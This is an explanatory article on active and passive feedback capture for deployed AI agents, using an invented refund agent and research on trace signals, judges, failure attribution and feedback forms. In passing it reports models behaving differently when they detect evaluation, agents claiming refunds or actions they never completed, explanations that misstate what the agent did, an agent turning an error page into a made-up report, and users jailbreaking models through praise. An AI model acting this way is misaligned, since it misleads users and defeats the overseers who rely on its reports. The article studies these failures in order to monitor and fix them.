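# Active and passive feedback capture for deployed AI agents, and how review findings recalibrate them

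## What are active and passive feedback capture?

Feedback capture is the collection of evidence about how well an AI system works once people are using it. It is especially relevant to AI agents, in which a language model takes a series of steps, often using tools, to complete a task for a user. In active capture, the organisation running the agent deliberately seeks evidence by asking users structured questions and having people review a planned sample of the agent's outputs. In passive capture, engineers infer failures from records that the system produces anyway.

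Most of those records are traces, each of which stores the inputs, steps, tool calls and output of one agent run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Agents also change things as they go, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

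### An invented example, and the feedback loop

In an invented example, an online shop's refund agent handles 100,000 tasks a month. In a typical task, a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, pays or refuses the refund, and sends a message explaining the result. Each month 3,900 tasks (3.9%) fail, or about 130 a day, and the other 96,100 succeed. A failure is a refund that the policy forbids, a refusal of money the shop owes, a wrong amount, or a confirmation of a payment that never went out. The shop doesn't know these totals because none of its 100,000 traces is labeled as a success or a failure.

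The shop acts on its evidence in a four-step loop. Several customers report a wrong refund amount (evidence). A reviewer reads their traces and sees that the agent refunded the list price of discounted goods (finding). An engineer limits the refund tool to the sum the customer paid (change). The team then runs the old cases through the new version and watches live traces for the same error (check). A stored case that every new version must pass is called a regression test. Anthropic recommends building the first test set from 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

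The check depends on record-keeping. *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models*, an entry in SE-ML's catalogue of machine-learning engineering practices, advises teams to store each piece of feedback with the original input and output and a timestamp, so that they can link it to a model version. Without that link, the shop cannot tell whether a complaint about a wrong amount concerns the agent before or after the repair.

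### Why tests before release are not enough

Testing the shop's agent only on a few hundred made-up requests would not have been enough. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same model can behave differently when it receives the same input twice. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in a test than in service. Anthropic, which generally favors automated tests, acknowledges that a test suite can create false confidence if it does not match real usage. For instance, a test set written in spring would have no questions about the Christmas returns window that the shop announces in November.

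For its report, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three virtual workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 participants from the NIST AI Consortium. (The report gives total attendance as over 250, though these figures add up to 216.) The centre's staff also reviewed literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87, and sorted statements from both sources by theme. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The report is therefore a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't estimate how common each problem is or test monitoring methods against each other.

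Rao and colleagues count any type of measurement after release as monitoring, so active and passive capture both qualify. They divide the field into six categories:

| Category | What it measures | An example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of refunds that follow the policy |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Outages of the payment tool |
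| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including transparency and output quality | Whether customers understand why the agent refused them |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Customers who trick the agent into paying |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Legal deadlines for refunds |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Effects on shoppers and clerks if most shops adopt such agents |

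The 3,900 failures fall mainly under functionality and human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature and drew the widest range of reported challenges. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. On functionality, they report a shortage of reliable labels, because after release, confirmation of whether an output was right often comes late, costs a lot or never arrives.

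Two of the questions the report leaves open concern how an organisation should gather feedback. One is how to reduce the burden on users. A workshop attendee expected people to ignore automated pop-up surveys, or to answer only when unhappy. The other is how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. Attendees wanted to know how to combine human annotation with a model that acts as judge, and the report cites a warning that human overseers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the report, includes both questions in a list of five.

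In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work to be done. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current name for AI.

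### Explicit and implicit feedback

Users supply part of the evidence through explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a report or a correction. Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from what the user does or says next. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main division in research on human-AI interaction, with clicks, skips and time spent on an item as typical implicit signals. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of a design guidebook, similarly treats implicit feedback as behavioural data from product logs.

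Much of a user's behaviour in a conversational system is text. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, look for implicit feedback in logs of users' conversations with language models. A customer seeking a refund who rephrases a question probably did not get a useful answer, though no one asked for a rating. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) divides feedback to agents more finely into evaluative, corrective, guidance and implicit feedback. Users give corrective feedback by editing or fixing what the agent did. Implicit feedback comes from user actions that the system has to interpret.

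The boundary between active and passive feedback is less firm than their definitions suggest. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes people who deliberately change their behaviour on recommendation platforms to steer what they see next. Their clicks look like implicit feedback in the log, but they are meant as instructions. Similarly, a customer seeking a refund can send three angry messages because they have learned that anger gets them a human clerk. Google PAIR also describes single acts that give both kinds of feedback. A public "like", for example, is both a message to other people and data for a recommendation model, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the user wants more of the same.

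### What "passive" means in different fields

Whether capture is active depends on the organisation's effort, while the user's intention determines whether feedback is explicit. Writers often conflate these distinctions, especially when they use the word "passive". Sharma and colleagues, for example, describe implicit feedback as "derived passively from users' behaviors", so in their usage behavioural signals are passive but ratings are not.

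Drug-safety monitoring draws the line elsewhere. ICH's *Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2004), a guideline that regulators and industry in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed, puts spontaneous reports under passive surveillance. These are unsolicited messages from health professionals or consumers, outside any study or organised collection scheme. A doctor who writes in about a patient's rash is being as explicit as anyone could be, yet the surveillance is passive, because the company waited for the letter. Active surveillance tries to count adverse events completely, through a continuous process organised beforehand. The guideline's examples include a short survey for patients who fill a prescription, and a review of medical records at a sample of sites. (The EU's AI Act gives the word legal weight as well, with a duty on providers of high-risk systems to monitor "actively and systematically".)

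Whether a feedback button counts as active or passive capture depends on who starts the exchange. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* describes a control on every output that the user may press at any time. Microsoft's *Request explicit feedback on selected system outputs* describes the companion design, in which the system picks certain outputs and asks about them. The request is active capture on any definition, while the unprompted button falls between active and passive. The shop designed the button and chose its questions, but customers decide which of the 100,000 tasks receive a verdict. An interface researcher would classify the presses as explicit feedback, and a drug-safety officer would classify them as passive surveillance. SE-ML's warning that "passive feedback mechanisms are often ignored" is closer to the second usage.

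The drug-safety guideline has a category similar to the button, called "stimulated reporting", in which a company encourages doctors to send in reports, for instance through site visits or mailings after a launch. ICH still classes this as a form of spontaneous reporting. The reports remain selective and can't be used to calculate an accurate incidence rate. Similarly, a banner reminding the refund agent's customers of the button would bring in more reports, but the shop still could not calculate the 3,900 figure from them.

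The analogy with medicine does not always hold. ICH counts automatic detection of abnormal values in computerised laboratory reports as active surveillance because it is set up in advance to find problems. An automatic scan of an agent's traces for error messages is very similar, but it is passive capture under the definition given at the start, because it uses only records that the agent produces anyway.

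### Three meanings of "calibration"

Once reviewers have confirmed which tasks failed, the organisation can use their verdicts to adjust its automated systems. This is called recalibration, and it covers three distinct jobs.

**Correcting a judge.** An automated judge is a language model or classifier that scores an agent's outputs in place of a person. To calibrate it, people grade some of the same traces and the team compares their verdicts with the judge's. The team then calculates sensitivity, the share of true failures that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of true successes that it doesn't flag. Agreement alone is a poor measure when failures are rare. A judge that passed every refund task would be right 96.1% of the time but have a sensitivity of zero. Anthropic uses "calibrated" in this sense when it advises teams to check model-based graders closely against human experts.

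**Correcting an agent's confidence.** Suppose the refund agent attaches an estimated risk of failure to each task. The estimates are calibrated if, among all tasks that receive the estimate r, a share r really fails:

P(failure | estimate = r) = r

If the agent estimates a 2% risk of failure for each of 1,000 tasks, about 20 should fail. If reviewers find 50 failures, the estimate for tasks of that kind should be 5%. Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. An agent that estimated a 3.9% risk for every task would be perfectly calibrated over the month, but its estimates would not help the shop find the tasks that fail.

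The escalation threshold is the estimated risk above which the agent must hand a task to a person. Data can inform the choice of threshold, but someone still has to weigh the cost of wrong refunds against the cost of clerks' time. If the shop lowers the threshold from 10% to 5%, clerks see more of the failures, but also more tasks that the agent would have handled correctly. ICH notes the same trade-off for software that searches drug reports for warning signs, where a high threshold means high specificity but low sensitivity.

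An error in one of these can spoil the others. Suppose the shop's threshold for sending tasks to a clerk is 4%. The agent keeps the 1,000 tasks it rated at 2%, although their true risk is 5% and a clerk should have seen them. The shop could discover this by checking the outcomes. But if it relies on a judge that misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms, it will count 25 failures instead of 50, a rate of 2.5%, and the agent's 2% estimate will look nearly right.

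## What can engineers infer from logs, and what do logs miss?

The strongest argument for logs is coverage. The refund agent leaves a trace of all 100,000 tasks each month, including those of customers who would never answer a survey. Collecting the traces takes none of the customers' time, and an engineer can read one seconds after the run ends. Chase (2026), in *Agent observability needs feedback to power learning*, points out that most users never leave a rating, while indirect signs of success or failure are noisier but often much more plentiful. (Chase heads LangChain, which sells software for storing and scoring traces.)

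Engineers can also use logs to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the logs were recorded. Once a reviewer discovers that the agent refunded the list price of discounted goods, an engineer can search the stored traces for every refund larger than the amount the customer paid. The search compares two recorded numbers, so it gives an exact count for the whole month, while a survey or a sample could only give an estimate. Chase recommends fixed rules like this one wherever a team already knows the failure pattern, because they are cheaper than asking a language model.

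For failures that nobody has described yet, engineers have to rely on signs that something may have gone wrong.

### Signals, from hard to soft

Hard signals are events that software records directly, such as an error code. Soft signals depend on an interpretation of what a person did next. Each has innocent explanations, as the refund agent's logs illustrate:

| Signal | What the log records | An innocent explanation |
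|---|---|---|
| Error or timeout | The payment service does not answer | The agent tried again and the refund went through |
| Failed tool call | The order lookup rejects a mistyped order number | The agent corrected the number at the next step |
| Loop | The agent makes the same lookup six times | The courier's tracking page was slow to update |
| Reverted action | A clerk cancels the agent's refund | The customer found the parcel |
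| Reopened ticket | The customer returns to a closed case | They have a new question about the same order |
| Rephrasing | The customer asks again in other words | They are adding a detail they forgot |
| Abandonment | The customer stops replying | They already have what they wanted |

The first three signals describe how the run went, but a run with problems can still produce a good result. A reverted action is better evidence about the outcome, because somebody looked at the result and chose to undo it. But reverted actions and reopened tickets may appear days later, so they lack the speed that makes logs attractive.

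Because failures are rare, most of the conversations flagged by a soft signal can also be successes. Suppose customers abandon 30% of the conversations in which the refund agent fails and 10% of those in which it succeeds. In a month, that gives 1,170 abandoned failures and 9,610 abandoned successes, so only about 11% of the abandoned conversations would be failures. An engineer who read every abandoned conversation would still miss 2,730 of the month's 3,900 failures.

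Some teams use a language model to look for several signals at once. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system in which a model scans complete traces for tool errors, abandonment, repetition, negative sentiment and attempts to repair a misunderstanding. If the model is confident enough or finds a tool error, a second model looks for the root cause. *TRACE* classifies tool errors and abandonment as "explicit" signals, although neither is explicit user feedback.

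Developers also use cruder methods. Chase cites press reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checked users' prompts against a list of frustrated words such as "horrible" and "awful". A rule like this takes almost no compute, but it misses unhappy users who stay polite.

### What a user's next message reveals

Liu and colleagues tested how well a model can find feedback in what users write. They used two public collections of conversations. The people in WildChat had free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Those in LMSYS were visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, so their conversations are shorter and contain more odd test questions. Following an earlier scheme, the researchers sorted every user message after the first into no feedback, positive feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback:

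- **Rephrasing:** the user words the request differently to get a better answer.
- **Pointing out an error without correcting it:** "That's the wrong amount."
- **Pointing out an error and correcting it:** "That's the wrong amount. I paid 40."
- **Asking for missing information:** "When will the money arrive?"

The researchers labeled 109 conversations by hand, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two researchers independently labeled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact kind. Feedback was very common. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained some, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. Most of the feedback was negative.

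The automatic detector, GPT-4o-mini prompted with examples, did much worse than the human readers. On whole conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback (its precision), and it found 36% of all the messages containing feedback (its recall). Its recall was 69% on an easier test, which used short excerpts that always ended in feedback, but live logs aren't divided into such excerpts.

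Positive feedback was a poor sign of good behaviour. Requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, many users were trying to "jailbreak" the model (talk it out of its safety rules) and used praise as encouragement. The refund agent has a milder version of this problem, since a customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids will probably say thank you.

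Using the feedback to improve models gave mixed results. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained small models on the rewrites. For Vicuna-7B trained on LMSYS data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised the score on a set of short questions from 6.53 to 6.68, but lowered the score on a harder set of real requests from 28.7 to 24.5. One explanation they offer is that the harder requests were already clear, and training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

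In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) also searched WildChat and found far less feedback. They had GPT-4o apply 18 rules, nine for satisfaction (such as thanks) and nine for dissatisfaction (such as a request for revision). Of 148,715 multi-turn conversations, about 12.8% contained feedback of either kind. Of the 628,467 utterances in those conversations, 4.4% expressed dissatisfaction.

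A weak detector can explain only part of the gap. For every 100 messages that contain feedback, a detector as poor as GPT-4o-mini would flag about 59 (36 correctly and 23 by mistake), so feedback would still look more than half as common as it is. The definitions probably matter more. "When will the money arrive?" is negative feedback under the first scheme, but under the second it counts only if GPT-4o decides that the earlier answer lacked detail. The samples also differ. There were only 34 WildChat conversations, only long conversations have a fifth message, and the LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already marked feedback. Nobody has applied both schemes to the same conversations, so the size of each effect is unknown. A figure such as "5% of customers were dissatisfied" therefore tells the shop little on its own. The shop can track it over time if the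 detector and its rules stay fixed, but can't compare it with another company's.

Both detectors are from 2024, but a more recent model has also struggled. The test in *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) was harder because users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. It covered 107 English conversations with ChatGPT, in which 17.8% of the 824 user messages followed such a response. Detectors were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly their average precision as they flag more and more messages. Random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message, and about 20% when also given the preceding response. In one example the researchers examined, it had apparently mistaken an ordinary change of subject for dissatisfaction. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples scored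 33%.

Liu's team labeled what a reader could see in the text, whereas Saito and colleagues tried to recover what users felt. This difference makes low scores less surprising, because many dissatisfied users don't write down their dissatisfaction, and those who do may be very brief. One user asked for a shop's Instagram biography and replied to the result with "SHORTER". One method of detecting unusual messages improved from 20% to 33% when it compared each message with the user's previous one. The dataset is small, so these figures are rough.

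Users also contradict themselves without noticing. A customer may ask for a refund to their card and later write, "Send it to my new address", as though they had asked for a replacement. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) found that models tend to follow the latest message without pointing out the conflict. Even when told to look for such conflicts, the models often classified them as normal dialogue.

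### Clean runs that are wrong

A task can fail without leaving an error, loop or complaint in the trace. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that report an action they never completed, such as a refund that does not appear in the database. Of its 9,876 runs from a customer-service benchmark with simulated customers, 1,730 failed. This "false success" made up 45–48% of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. This check may explain the difference, but only one domain allowed it, with 15 cases.

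Language models that judged the runs missed most false successes, partly because they treated confident closing messages as evidence of completion. A simple classifier trained on word patterns caught 72% of the false successes when allowed to flag 10% of runs for review, though half of its flags were false alarms. It lost much of its accuracy when moved between airline and retail tasks, and needed 50 to 100 labeled examples of each class to recover. The classifier therefore still depends on someone first confirming whether runs succeeded.

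The shop could avoid guessing in this case by comparing every "refund sent" message with its payment records. But the comparison would not catch a refund that the policy forbids. When the agent issues one, the payment tool works, the records match the message and the customer is pleased.

Wrong data can also enter a run without producing an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines well-formed responses from 15 real web services that carry a success code but contain the wrong number. In its tests, an agent without protection gave wrong answers 74% of the time. Adding a monitor that attached warnings to suspect results barely helped, since the agent still reported the number in 64% of the runs with a warning. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents typically accept faulty data the first time they receive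 it, before any retry. A rule that searches for retries or loops would therefore miss these cases.

An agent's own explanation may not match what it did. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a database query to answer a business question. The agent may explain that it left out trial accounts when the query it ran included them. An engineer who reads only the explanation would pass the run.

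*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 such incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant agent, which had 4,286 automated tests. In one incident, a logging fault put an error page into the agent's stored data. The model turned it into a report on a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and sent it to the user as a routine digest. The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output eventually caught about 70% of the silent failures. That percentage can't be applied to agents in general because Wu operated the system, wrote the paper with an AI assistant's help, and included only incidents during which all the automated indicators looked healthy at some point.

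### Finding the step that went wrong

Engineers who know that a run failed still have to find out where it went wrong. Suppose a customer has two orders and the refund agent opens the wrong one at step 2. At step 4 it checks that order against the refund policy, at step 6 it pays the wrong amount, and at step 7 it confirms the payment. The failure becomes visible at step 6, but the payment tool did what the agent asked. An engineer works backwards, comparing each step's input with its output, to find the first step that produced wrong output from correct input.

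Researchers disagree about which step to blame. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error which nobody later repairs, which would be step 2 here. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure becomes inevitable, which would be step 4 if the check there was supposed to catch a wrong order. Both definitions are useful, since the first leads to a better lookup and the second to a better check, but scores based on them are not directly comparable.

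Automatic methods use a model to search the log for the source of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark in which people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The paper found that a model identified the agent better when it read the whole log at once, and the step better when it read the log piece by piece.

Newer models still miss about half of the faulty steps. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 126 failed runs from Who&When. GPT-5.5 identified the faulty step in 45% of the runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45–50% across repeated tests. Random choice was right in 12%.

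A shortlist of suspect steps may be more practical than a single answer. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple ranking model on the words and character patterns in each step. On the same 126 runs, its first choice was right 37% of the time, but its top three included the faulty step 78% of the time. These runs average only about nine steps, though, so three steps are a third of the trace. Results also varied greatly with the choice of test, as the method found 91% of errors that researchers had planted in traces but only 27% of the natural failures in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

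Long traces are harder still to diagnose. The 1,140 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected average 156 steps, and the original error typically lies 48 steps before the end. Their method summarises segments of the trace, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether each error came from an earlier instruction. Using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found the exact step in 24% of runs, against 13% for the best of five other methods. When two people labeled the same run independently, they chose the same step 40% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. Experts settled these disagreements before scoring, but a reasonable engineer might still give some of the answers marked wrong.

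Breaking up the trace also helps on another benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), which asks a model to mark every error and name its type. Its 148 traces contain 841 errors. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on traces from research questions and 5% on traces from software repairs. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% and 1.4% when it read whole traces. When it judged each model call and tool call separately, as part of a larger system, the scores rose to 61.6% and 63.8%. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which developed the system. The paper's scores are the share of reported errors that match a human label in both place and type, so errors the system misses don't lower them.

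All these methods can use only what the team stores. Chen and colleagues gave a model 220 failed runs with different parts of the record removed. The model found the decisive step in 17% of cases when it had only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when it also had the inputs and details of the system's setup. Rerunning the agent from suspected steps, to see whether a change would have prevented the failure, raised the rate to 33%. The refund agent's traces should therefore include the policy text and order data it saw, as well as its messages.

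### Privacy limits on reading logs

Complete traces are also the most intrusive. The shop's traces contain names, addresses, purchase histories and anything else customers mention, such as an illness that delayed a return. Deleting the inputs would protect customers, but it would make failures harder to diagnose. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, removing only the inputs cut the share of steps found from 30% to 19%.

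Removing personal details from the text is an unreliable compromise. For another part of their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues published records of 1,187 agent configurations after deleting the descriptions that people had written, but earlier public versions containing those descriptions remain accessible in the project's history. They scanned the edited records for seven patterns, including email addresses and phone numbers, and found none. They warn that indirect identifiers could remain. Similarly, a refund trace without a name could still identify the only customer in a small town who bought a certain item.

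Aggregate analysis lets staff learn from conversations without reading them. In Clio, which Anthropic presented in 2024, a language model summarises each conversation while leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of groups above a minimum size. Anthropic has since used Clio to report the kinds of work people do with its Claude models.

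For the shop, a similar system could reveal a growing group of conversations about smaller-than-expected refunds. It would not show which step produced the wrong amount, and a fault affecting only five customers might never form a group large enough to appear. Someone with permission would still have to open individual traces to investigate either problem.

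## How should an agent ask its users for feedback?

Customers know some things the refund agent's traces don't contain, such as whether the money arrived and whether the explanation made sense. They usually don't know the refund policy or what happened inside the agent. A good feedback request therefore asks customers about the parts of the task they can judge, once they are able to judge them.

### When to ask, and whom

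SE-ML recommends asking at natural breakpoints, where a question doesn't interrupt the user's task. The end of a conversation is an obvious one. But when a conversation with the refund agent ends, the customer can't yet know whether the payment will reach their account, so the shop could ask about the decision and the explanation straight away, and about the payment a few days later.

Microsoft's guideline on requesting feedback for selected outputs suits products where a permanent feedback button would be difficult or dangerous to offer, and teams that need opinions on one feature or from one group of users. The team decides how often to ask, and whether to ask everyone or different groups in rotation. Microsoft warns that requests can disrupt the product if they come too often or at a bad moment, and that the rule for choosing whom to ask can bias the data.

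If the shop asked only customers who received a refund, for example, it would never hear from people the agent wrongly refused. Asking after randomly chosen tasks avoids this problem. At a rate of one task in 50, the shop sends 2,000 requests a month, and on average 78 go to customers whose task failed. However, the shop can't control which customers answer.

### Ratings, reasons, corrections and comments

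More detailed feedback is more useful, but it also takes more effort to give:

| Type | Example | What the shop learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Thumbs-down | The customer is unhappy | It gives no cause, and the customer may simply dislike the policy |
| Reason code | "Wrong amount" | The kind of failure, in a form that software can count | Customers can choose only reasons that the shop thought of |
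| Correction | "40, not 30" | What the customer thinks is right | The customer may be mistaken or ask for too much |
| Free text | "You deducted a voucher I never used" | Causes that nobody anticipated | It takes time to write and to read |

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much the extra detail helps. They took a strong model's answers to hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had another model plant an error in each. They then asked two models to improve the answers. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, fixed 49% of the errors without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. The larger one, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86%, 90%, 93% and 96% under the same four conditions.

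These figures overstate how much feedback helps, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback always identified the problem correctly. Feedback from real conversations also helped, raising the share of resolved issues from 26% to 53% for the smaller model and from 70% to 89% for the larger one. But on those conversations, the automated grader's results agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24).

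Only about 48% of the real feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the rest expressed personal preferences, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Similarly, a customer may give a thumbs-down to a correct refusal. The shop's form should therefore separate "the agent made a mistake" from "I don't like the rule".

A common compromise is to ask for detail only after a bad rating. In *Generative AI feedback*, a pattern in Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape design system, a thumbs-down opens a list of reasons and an optional text box. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, used a similar form with ten chatbots for rheumatology patients in Germany. For 125 of the 190 disliked answers, the reason was "insufficient", which gives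 a developer little idea what to add. The free-text comments were more specific; one patient wanted a paragraph comparing MRI with CT scans. Preset reasons work better when they name something an engineer can look up, such as a wrong amount.

### A form for the refund agent

The following form takes a satisfied customer one tap:

| Field | Filled in by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Customer | "Did we handle your refund request correctly?" Yes / No / I can't tell yet |
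| Reason (after "No") | Customer | Refused money I am owed / Too little / Too much / Money hasn't arrived / Wrong order / Unclear explanation / I disagree with the policy / Other |
| Correction (after "No") | Customer | "What should have happened?", with the agent's order and amount already filled in for editing |
| Comment (optional) | Customer | Free text, with a reminder to leave out bank and health details |
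| Link | Software | The trace, and the message or payment in question |
| Versions | Software | The agent, prompt and refund policy in use at the time |
| Request | Software | Whether the shop asked or the customer volunteered, when the form appeared, and whether the customer answered |

The link prevents a pitfall Microsoft lists, that users may not know which output they are rating. Without it, a customer with two orders could complain about one while the shop investigates the other. The last field lets the shop analyse answers from randomly chosen customers separately from volunteered complaints.

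Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets*, a guide to its software for developing AI applications, recommends storing human judgements on the trace. It distinguishes feedback, which evaluates what the system did, from an "expectation", which records what the system should have done. A trace with an expectation can serve as a test case for later versions. In the refund form, the customer's correction is only a possible expectation. If a customer writes "40, not 30", a clerk should check the order before the team uses 40 as the right answer in a regression test.

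### Approvals, rejections and edits

An agent can also propose an action and wait for a person to approve, reject or edit it. The refund agent might ask a customer to confirm the order and amount, or ask a clerk to approve an unusually large refund. Their decisions provide feedback without a separate form.

Microsoft's training module *Build active learning from human feedback* shows how a fictional retailer could use these decisions. A manager who rejects a proposal picks from a short list of reasons, such as a misread policy or an action outside the agent's authority. Each month, the team turns a sample of the rejections into regression tests. The module also treats approval as proof that the agent was right, stating that if a manager approves an exception to the returns policy, "that proposal was correct".

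People approve requests too readily for an agent to rely safely on their approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. They look harder at the agent's plans and reject 39% of them. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom was shown one clearly dangerous command per session. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

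If clerks had to approve all 100,000 refund decisions and were no more attentive than these testers, they would reject about 530 of the 3,900 failures and approve the other 3,370. Even if they never rejected a correct decision, 3.4% of the approved decisions would be wrong, compared with 3.9% without review. Clerks who caught 80% of failures would reduce that to 0.8%. Real clerks may well do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. But until the shop measures how many failures its clerks catch, it can't tell how much their approval lowers the chance that a decision is wrong.

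Professionals can also accept bad advice when the stakes are high. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model advised clinicians. A panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record.

Rejections and edits usually carry more information than approvals because the person had to do more than click "approve". Changing an amount from 30 to 40 shows the error and the proposed correction. Other edits only change the tone of a message, so the shop should record changes to the decision, amount and wording separately. Approval is weakest as evidence when it comes from someone who benefits from a mistake, such as a customer who has little reason to reject a refund that is too large.

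### "Feedback by Design": helping people explain what is wrong

Even people who want to help often write only "wrong" or "try again". In "Feedback by Design", Sharma and colleagues studied why this happens and whether a better interface would help. They first interviewed 16 people for 30 minutes each. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks.

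The most common complaint, from 10 participants, was that the chatbot lost track of the goal. People typically responded by repeating the request, starting a new chat or doing the work themselves. Most of the less experienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback.

The researchers analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which hold that people in a conversation should be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. They identified four barriers to good feedback, each with a cause on both sides:

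| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts away from the goal | Restarts or gives up |
| Verifiability | Makes claims without reliable evidence | Skips the checking |
| Communication | Fails to ask what an unclear request means | Struggles to put the problem into words |
| Informativeness | Provides too much or too little | Provides too little detail to act on |

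They then built FeedbackGPT, which resembles ChatGPT but has extra aids for giving feedback. The paper's introduction counts six aids, but its description lists seven:

- comments and highlights on particular passages
- undo and redo
- a side panel in which the model asks questions to turn a vague complaint into an instruction
- one-tap shortcuts for common requests
- advice on a message before the user sends it
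- a button that makes the model explain how it interpreted the feedback
- a side-by-side view of different responses

Twenty people tested it in sessions of about an hour. Each wrote two texts, such as a fellowship application, using ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other, in random order. They spent at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers then coded every message that contained feedback:

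| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that refers to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that says specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

Better feedback didn't make people noticeably happier with the results. On a five-point scale, they rated the finished text 3.91 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT, and rated their productivity 3.65 and 3.63, respectively. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

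The study is too small to support many conclusions about other users or tasks. The participants were volunteers who already knew how to use chatbots, and 13 were men. They tried all the aids together, so the results don't show which ones helped. Length is also a doubtful measure of quality, particularly because FeedbackGPT adds the highlighted passages to the user's message. Nobody tested whether the feedback would help a team improve its product.

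Few customers would spend 20 minutes helping a refund agent, but the shop could borrow two of the simpler ideas. Customers could tap the incorrect line in the agent's message, and the agent could ask one follow-up question when a complaint is vague. The shop would need to test whether these changes help its own customers.

### How many people answer?

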